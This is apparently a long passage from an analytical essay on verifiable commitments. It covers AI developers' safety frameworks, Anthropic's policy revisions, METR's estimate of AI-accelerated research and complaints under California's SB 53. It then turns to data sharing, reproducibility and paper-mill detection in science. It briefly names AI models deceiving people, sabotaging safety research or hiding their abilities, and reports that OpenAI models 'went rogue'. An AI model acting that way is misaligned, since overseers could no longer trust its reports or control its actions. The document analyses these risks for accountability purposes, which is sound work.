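This works less well for a developer, which can use its own models long before the public can. It would have to register before training produced a usable version, and outsiders would need some evidence of when that happened. Alternatively, an outside organisation could write the tasks and withhold them until the developer had filed its plan. The developer could still practise on similar tasks, but it could not choose its prompts based on how well they scored on the real ones.

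### A preregistered release

At least one developer has preregistered the evaluation of a model it released, though this was a single researcher with a small model. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) describes registering the evaluation of an initial version on 1 October 2026 at 00:36 UTC. At 15:31 the same day, Li filed an amendment to cover a different version, the one later released, before it had made any test predictions. The following afternoon, Li fixed the release candidate and recorded the hashes of its calibration files before beginning the test.

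Li had already tested the first version on the same data, and the amendment disclosed three decisions about the released model that drew on those results. Readers can therefore see that the second test was less independent than the first. The whole process took less than two days, which suggests that registration itself need not delay a release. But the evaluation measured how well the model made predictions, not whether it was dangerous, and Li had far less at stake than a company with a product to sell.

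It is harder to establish whether any large developer has preregistered a safety test. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration but mention no company that does. Companies may write plans for internal use or file them privately with an outside evaluator. Such plans could make their tests more careful, but readers can't tell whether a plan exists unless the company publishes at least a dated hash of it.

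## Safety thresholds published in advance and the laws that bind companies to them

Large developers rarely, if ever, preregister their safety tests publicly, but many publish a safety framework, which serves part of the same purpose. In the framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Because the company writes this down before it tests the model, readers can later compare its promises with its conduct.

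METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These policies still bind companies less tightly than a protocol binds the investigators in a clinical trial, because they usually specify the danger but not the test for it, and a company can rewrite its policy at any time.

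### How a threshold leads to a response

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. The threshold for automated research is the most precise. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

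"Dramatically" means at least doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. The new rate must be at least double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

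If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search those records for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews.

| Stage | What Anthropic has fixed | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
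| Threshold | A doubling of the earlier rate of progress | How to measure progress, and what rate to expect without AI |
| Test | A risk report every three to six months | Which evaluations will decide the matter |
| Decision | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make it | How strong the evidence must be |
| Response | Security projects, records, behavioural tests, outside review | How much of each is enough |

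Crossing the threshold does not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also commits to delaying if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

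### A measurement close to the line

In November 2026 the threshold for automated research got an outside test. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

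The best estimate is just below 2, but the interval extends well above it. Anthropic's policy does not specify whether the estimate or the interval should count. The plan of the imaginary developer Larkfield allowed a release without extra safeguards only if the whole interval lay below the threshold, so METR's result would have triggered the response under that plan. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

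Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company told investors in an amended filing that it might soon reach the threshold but that no current model had yet done so. By 10 November the company had changed "may imminently meet" to "has met", according to a third-hand account in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item that cites a research-administration body called CASRAI.

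If the report is right, publishing the threshold helped, because a stated doubling gave outsiders a figure to compare with their own. A company that had promised only to watch for "dramatic acceleration" could have gone on disputing what the words meant. Outsiders could make the comparison only because Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Few companies have written anything so specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

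Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
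| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median by copying commitments that its competitors have already made. But no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the criterion that matters most for a safety claim, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to holding them to account.

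The absolute scores depend on a demanding benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors. A young industry would probably do badly against standards that airlines took decades to develop. The scores also involve judgement, and they measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether it keeps it, so a company can score well on promises it later withdraws. The company with the highest score rewrote its framework two months after the study appeared.

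### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework tied each danger threshold to a set of required safeguards. The strictest set defined in detail was ASL-3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before the company had that security in place, the company would "pause training" until it did. It would also withdraw a released model if it could not make the model safe enough even with temporary measures.

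The promise had an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total danger. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the old requirements into measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy made pausing the default and allowed an exception based on a rival's behaviour. Under the new policy, Anthropic continues by default and has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

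In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. The company could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

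Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on the thresholds being vague, but it was a forecast. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", and the footnote in the old policy already covered it. The uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason for dropping the promise, because the old policy covered that too. It required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't rule that out, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards on that basis in 2025.

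### What the critics said

Anthropic disclosed the change in advance, and Mowshowitz thanked it for that. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another in future. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time. The new policy supports this reading, since Anthropic describes the targets in its accompanying safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments.

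On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself and calling for limits on its political influence, according to Techkoll. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, and the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage.

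Well-known signatories are not evidence about how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and outsiders cannot easily check what the company told investors in private.

Anthropic did slow down later that month, though no rule required it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays". This is some evidence for the company's view that it can be cautious without a binding promise.

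However, outsiders have little way of checking the delay. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the technology blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic could have made the delay easier to verify by posting a dated hash of its training schedule in the autumn and showing the schedule to an auditor later.

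### Honest revision and outcome switching

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since they wrote the first ones when language models could do little more than chat. The COMPare team accepted changes to a trial's outcomes if the investigators declared and explained them. Anthropic does fairly well by that standard because it publishes old versions of its policy and a list of changes with its reasons for them.

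A declared change can still be self-serving. Investigators in a blinded trial can show that they changed an outcome measure before they knew which patients had received the drug. A developer cannot show the equivalent, because it sees its own models' abilities throughout and can tell which of its rules are about to become burdensome. Readers therefore need to know what the company had learned when it made the change, and whether the old rule would have required something that the new one does not.

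In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted falling short in a few ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out basic elicitation techniques in some tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse tests. It also replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement, explaining that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and a company trying to deceive would be unlikely to volunteer its failures. But a careless company would also relax a rule just after missing it.

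Another change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights, and against insiders compromised by a state. The company argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect.

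A third change was hard to notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company released its first ASL-3 model, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully done so. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history did not mention that the company had dropped the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the page showed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. The current policy's list of changes states plainly that the company dropped the promise in March 2025.

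Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated research several times. In February 2026 a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July change made the threshold harder to cross at a time when, by METR's later estimate, progress was already accelerating. But it made little difference to the outcome, because METR measured a rise in the overall rate of progress, which still counts under the new wording. This looks more like honest clarification than outcome switching, and readers can tell because Anthropic kept the earlier wording and explained the change.

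A better record would state, for each change, which test results the company already had when it made the change. The company's next report would then judge its models by both the old rule and the new one. If the verdicts agreed, the revision would be harmless. If only the new rule let the company proceed, readers would know to examine the company's reasons for the change closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on policy changes since the previous report, where such a comparison would fit naturally.

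Anthropic already keeps a record of this kind for its less formal goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal in its original wording, with its target date and outcome. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways round its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, by 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can at least see that it didn't change the target afterwards.

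### California's law and the first complaint

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 adds a legal penalty. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess danger thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

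The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is worth about $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine would be less than a millionth of its value. The fine alone could hardly outweigh what a large developer gains when people believe its safety claims. A public finding that it had misled people about safety might cost it much more in lost customers and investors.

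The law may also encourage companies to promise less or write more vaguely, since it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Companies can choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

The first prominent complaint depended on vague wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time applied the safeguards for its "High" level of cybersecurity risk. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's framework also called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project,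 a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated California's law by releasing the model without these special safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that the company said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model, which explained that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification with the model, when it already knew what each reading would require. A researcher who explained an ambiguously defined outcome only in the finished paper would invite the same suspicion. If OpenAI had amended the framework before testing the model, the dispute would have been about whether the rule was wise rather than whether the company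 had followed it.

A more serious allegation followed in July. At the higher "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing a model, whether or not it plans to release the model. After OpenAI models went rogue, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a model in use inside the company appeared to have met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project read the criteria the same way. Neither had the company's test results. They relied on the published threshold and the models' reported behaviour, and outsiders could not have made this complaint if OpenAI had kept its framework private.

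### European and federal scrutiny

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. As METR quotes it, the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Signatories send their framework and a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Under the Code, companies are expected to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive details. An official may therefore be able to check a claim that the public has to take on trust. The Code's value as a signal to the public depends on whether the AI Office would speak up if it found a discrepancy.

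In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. A developer's false statement about the safety of its product could count as such a practice. When the agency investigates a company, it can demand internal documents and sworn testimony.

An agency with this power to read a company's test logs and question its executives under oath could considerably raise the chance of exposure, a part of the signalling condition that a small fine leaves almost unchanged. For the developer with partly invented records, a higher chance of exposure was enough to make faking unprofitable, even though the penalty stayed the same. But the agency can raise that chance only for claims a company has chosen to make, so a developer that promises nothing about safety has less to fear from it.

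## Shared data and code in scientific journals

Most scientists share their data and code only if they choose to or their journal requires it. Enough have done so for researchers to compare papers with shared files and papers without them. A reader can learn a good deal from shared files about whether the authors reported their numbers accurately, but much less about whether the finding is true. The files have been most useful when someone checked them for mistakes.

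### Reproducing results from 600 papers

The largest study of the question is SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers examined claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. They tested reproducibility (getting the same result from the same data and analysis) and replicability (getting a similar result from new data). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the main findings, which came out in April 2026. The centre coordinated much of the work and also campaigns for open research, so it had some interest in finding that openness helps.

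Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind a random sample of 600 papers. They searched the papers, online repositories and the authors' websites, then emailed the authors for whatever was missing. They obtained data for 24%. Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, including some for which they had to rebuild the dataset. They counted a result as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the paper, and as approximately reproduced if each came within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for p-values. They reproduced 54% of the papers precisely and 74% at least approximately.

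Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. Analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers with both data and code, but only 11% of those whose datasets they had to reconstruct from public sources such as census records. For papers with data but no code, the rate was 43% in the accepted manuscript, though that figure comes from only about 22 papers.

### Why the gap is only a correlation

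The two groups of papers faced different tests, so the difference between 77% and 11% does not measure how much more careful the sharing authors were. An analyst who has the authors' code often needs to do little more than run it, which was enough for 63% of the papers with data and code. An analyst who starts from census files has to work out which records the authors dropped, how they combined categories and how they handled missing answers. A wrong guess counts as a failure even if the paper contains no mistakes.

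Authors who shared their data and code may also have differed from those who didn't. People who keep tidy files find it easier to publish them, and a simple analysis is easier to share and to reproduce. Sharing also varies by field. Miske and colleagues obtained data for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education.

Journal rules might explain some of this. In journals with no relevant policy, data were available for 16% of papers, and analysts precisely reproduced 40% of those they tried. In journals that required sharing, that rate was 65% to 72%, depending on the policy. Miske and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they looked for the pattern in a follow-up analysis. The rules may have led authors to organize their work more carefully, or the journals may have attracted authors who already did. They also point out that a burdensome rule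 could make reproducibility worse if authors complied by posting files that nobody else could use.

The share of these journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025. As with compulsory trial registration, readers will learn less about an author from the fact that they complied, but the files will be just as useful to anyone who checks them.

When a paper's data are missing, readers can't tell whether its results are right, but the missing data aren't evidence that the results are wrong. Of the 600 papers, including those without usable data, SCORE's analysts could confirm the results of only about one in six.

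### Reproducible results that do not replicate

Rerunning a paper's code can confirm the published number but does not show what else the researchers tried, so reproducibility offers little protection against p-hacking. Rerunning the code also can't reveal a badly designed experiment or a sample that was unusual by chance.

SCORE tested replicability separately in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, for which Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers with new data. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 49% of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples probably don't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large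 as the original.

The 49% rate depends on how success is defined, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded.

SCORE found at most a weak connection between whether papers could be reproduced and whether they replicated, which suggests that sharing data and code is not a good guide to truth. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, another paper from the project, compared reproducibility, replicability and robustness, which means getting a similar result from the same data with a different but reasonable analysis. The three pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.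 Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably unreliable, because the researchers chose papers for the robustness tests partly based on whether they had reproduced.

Fields can rank very differently on reproducibility and replicability. According to *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, economics had nearly the highest reproducibility, at 70%, and the lowest replicability, at 43%. Education had the lowest reproducibility, at 25%, and the highest replicability, at 63%. These rankings could easily change with more data, since the replication figure for education comes from 13 papers. But they don't support the idea that fields with better data and code files have more dependable findings.

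*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, all in 12 leading journals that required authors to share data and code. Independent teams reproduced about 85% of the results. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. The original articles also had a surplus of results just above the threshold for significance, the same pattern that Brodeur and colleagues looked for in economics experiments. Compulsory sharing evidently did not stop researchers or journals from favouring significant results.

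Within that group, articles whose authors also supplied raw data or the code that cleaned it were no more robust than the others. Nearly all the articles came with some data and code, however, so the comparison cannot show what happens when authors share nothing. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, which suggests that the 72% may be too high. The teams needed the shared files to find these weaknesses.

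People were fairly good at predicting whether findings would replicate. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, compared with about 50% for guessing. Three automated methods from about 2019, before large language models were in wide use, performed inconsistently. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, said that newer AI systems did terribly in the first round of a later competition but came close to the human forecasters in the second (Brown, 2026, *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*).

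### Data sharing in suspected paper-mill articles

Sharing might be more informative about outright fraud. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake research articles and sell places on the author list. Vines and Kaube predicted in their peacock's-tail essay that such authors would avoid practices that invite scrutiny. In January 2026, Vines, Kaube and colleagues tested this prediction on articles from the open-access publisher PLOS and a comparison set from other publishers.

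The researchers used a program called Papermill Alarm, which compares an article with known products of paper mills. Of about 107,500 PLOS articles, it flagged 3%, marking 1,446 as very similar to such products and another 1,757 as somewhat similar. Among articles whose research produced new data, the data had been put online for about 17% of the flagged ones and 32% of the others.

The likelihood ratio is 32/17, or about 1.9, so sharing is nearly twice as common among the unflagged articles. To see what this means for an editor, imagine 10,000 submissions with the same proportions:

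| | Flagged | Not flagged | Proportion flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 300 | 9,700 | 3.0% |
| New data shared | 51 | 3,104 | 1.6% |
| New data not shared | 249 | 6,596 | 3.6% |

Learning that the authors shared their data should lower an editor's estimate of the chance that an article is flagged from 3% to 1.6%, and learning that they did not should raise it only to 3.6%. An editor who rejected every article without shared data would reject about 26 unflagged articles for each flagged one. These figures are approximate because the 3% covers all PLOS articles, while the sharing rates cover only those with new data.

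Some of the difference probably reflects researchers' countries rather than their willingness to face scrutiny, because countries differ both in how often researchers share data and in how many suspected paper-mill articles they produce. Vines and colleagues therefore looked separately at 7,468 articles with new data whose corresponding authors gave a Chinese institution as their first affiliation. In this group, 19% of the flagged articles had shared data, compared with 27% of the others, a ratio of 1.4. About a fifth of all the articles in the group were flagged. Among those that shared data, the figure was 15%, still far above the 3.6% for PLOS articles in general that share nothing, so an editor who knows only that an article shares data can't judge well how likely it is to be flagged.

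Conference talks gave a higher ratio, about 7. Vines and colleagues found a matching talk or seminar for 2.8% of unflagged articles and 0.4% of flagged ones, and concluded that an editor who finds one can be almost certain that the article is not from a mill. But an editor could already be 97% certain of that before looking, and the 0.4% represents a single article. A matching talk for one more flagged article would have halved the ratio to about 3.5. Finding no talk is almost no evidence that an article is from a mill, since the search found none for 97% of the unflagged articles.

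The authors have a commercial interest in these results. Vines founded DataSeer, whose software measured the data sharing, Kaube co-founded Cassyni, which supplied the records of talks, and Adam Day runs Clear Skies, which sells Papermill Alarm. They disclose these roles and describe the findings as correlations. A flag measures resemblance and does not prove fraud. If journals began to reward shared data, a paper mill could generate a spreadsheet along with the article, and the modest ratio of 1.9 would probably shrink.

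### Inspecting the records of clinical trials

Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, found much stronger evidence by reading the data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had individual patient data (a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement) for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscript and its supporting documents for the other 373.

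Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trials with patient records and in 2% of those without. "False" data covered copied tables, blocks of duplicated numbers, impossible values and incorrect calculations, so it included some honest mistakes. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if it was so flawed that a journal would have had to retract it, and judged that 26% of the trials with records and 1% of those without were zombies.

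The contrast between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of seeing the records, because at first the journal asked for them only when a trial already looked suspicious. In early 2019 it began asking for them routinely from seven countries that submitted many trials: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. In a fairer comparison, covering all trials from those countries, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 184 (7%) before the change and 50 of 126 (40%) after it. Most of the earlier problems had probably gone unnoticed, since researchers there are unlikely to have become six times as careless or dishonest in so short a time.

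Summary statistics would not have exposed most of these trials. Carlisle had previously caught fabricated studies by testing whether the averages for traits such as age and weight were too alike or too different between treatment groups. In this sample, that test gave no strong warning for 61 of the 73 trials with false data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024), a later study of submissions to the same journal, found that problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to tell from the rest.

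According to the theory of costly signals, a researcher with an invented dataset should refuse to share it, yet dozens sent theirs to the journal. An editor who treated receiving a spreadsheet as a sign of honesty would have been wrong almost half the time. The journal discovered the false data only because Carlisle sorted the columns, looked for repeated sequences and recalculated the results.

Even then, the inspection missed problems. Carlisle spent hours editing one trial before noticing, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial after five revisions and only then asked for the records. Copied segments became obvious once Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

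Carlisle worked alone, knew who had written each paper and admits that the "zombie" label was a matter of opinion. Prior suspicion of some authors or countries may have influenced the verdicts. The paper's online supplement gives the reasoning for each trial, so readers can dispute individual verdicts.

Carlisle later found that 24 of the trials with false data had been published, 21 of them in other journals. *Anaesthesia*'s inspection had protected most of its own readers, but it did not help other editors because it was private.

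### Data "available on request"

In many papers, researchers promise to share their data on request. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share it. About 7% supplied the data, and the rest declined or did not reply.

Authors behave differently when a journal is deciding whether to publish their work. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient records for 68 trials under review in 2023 and 2024. Authors provided them for 59 trials, or 87%, although only 12 of the manuscripts had said that data were available on request. One group refused to send anything unless the journal accepted the paper, and another withdrew its submission.

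The request had a benefit before anyone analysed the files. Researchers on six trials (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts and wanted to correct them. Nobody had pointed out a problem, and they had apparently checked their work because someone else was about to.

An editor can reject a paper, but a stranger who asks for its data two years after publication has no leverage. A promise to share data on request does not bind authors, though many may have meant it at the time. By the time a request arrives, the student who ran the analysis may have left, and the files may be lost or unintelligible. Patient confidentiality can also be a real obstacle.

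In another audit, *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) requested the code for 1,206 articles that used the European Social Survey. They asked only for code because anyone can download the survey data. After up to three reminders, 35% of authors had shared their code, and confidentiality cannot explain why the rest had not.

Krähmer and colleagues then tried to reproduce 699 results from 100 of the articles with code. They matched 51% of the numbers exactly. Another 26% came out differently, usually by a small amount and with no sign that the authors had favoured stronger results. For the remaining 23%, the attempt failed, mostly because code was missing, incomplete or poorly documented. Across both stages, a reader trying to check a published result would have got an exact match about 18% of the time (0.35 × 0.51).

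### Badges for open data

Since requests so often fail, some journals try to persuade authors to publish their data from the start. In January 2014 *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles whose authors had put their data in an open repository. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, compared it with four psychology journals that had no badges. Before 2014, 2.5% of articles in *Psychological Science* reported open data. The figure rose to 39% in the first half of 2015, while the other journals stayed at around 2% to 3%.

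When an article claimed to have data on a website or in a repository, Kidwell and colleagues also checked whether the data were there and opened the files to see whether they looked complete.

| Articles that claimed to have data online | Number | Data found | Data complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science*, with badge | 46 | 100% | 83% |
| *Psychological Science*, no badge, after January 2014 | 18 | 78% | 39% |
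| Journals without badges | 37 | 41% | 16% |

In the badge period, 38 of the 45 *Psychological Science* articles with complete data carried a badge, compared with 8 of the 19 with incomplete or missing data. Articles with complete data were therefore about twice as likely to carry one. A badge was some evidence that a reader would find a full set of files, and stronger evidence than a statement alone that the data were online.

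It is less clear whether badges caused the increase in sharing. Several of the study's researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which developed the badges. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* relates Hilda Bastian's criticisms, including that the journal in that study had introduced four other measures in the same year. At *Biostatistics*, an observational study found that data sharing rose 7.6% after badges were introduced, but found no effect on code sharing.

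Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) ran the first randomised trial of badges for data sharing, reported in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* They emailed researchers whose papers were under review at the medical journal *BMJ Open* to tell them about data sharing, and offered half of them a badge if they shared their data. Data were shared for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.9 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.0), so the trial is compatible with badges greatly reducing the odds of sharing, greatly increasing them or having no effect.

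The result is more informative about the absolute rate of sharing. With 2 of 57 papers sharing, the true rate among authors who were offered a badge is probably below about 12%. That would still allow a worthwhile improvement, but a jump to 39%, as at *Psychological Science*, is very unlikely. The researchers had planned for 171 papers in each group but recruited too slowly to reach that number. Medical authors have more reason than most psychologists to worry about confidentiality. In both groups, 56% of the final papers included a statement that data were available on request.

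Even a complete dataset may not be enough to reproduce a paper's results. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a check of 25 articles in *Psychological Science* that earned the open-data badge in 2014 and 2015. The checkers could reproduce the numbers in nine without help and in six more after consulting the authors. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, usually because the articles did not explain the analysis clearly.

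### Graded badges in computing

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, awards separate badges for different kinds of check. Its policy, *Artifact Review and Badging*, uses "artifacts" to mean the code, data and other digital materials behind a paper.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the materials in a permanent public archive |
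| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers found the materials documented, complete, relevant to the paper and able to run |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | Reviewers also found them good enough for others to build on |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' materials |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' materials |

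A paper can earn the first badge without anyone having run the code. It can also earn an "Evaluated" badge without making the code public, if reviewers have access to it. This kind of confidential inspection may suit companies that cannot publish everything, though readers then have to trust the reviewers.

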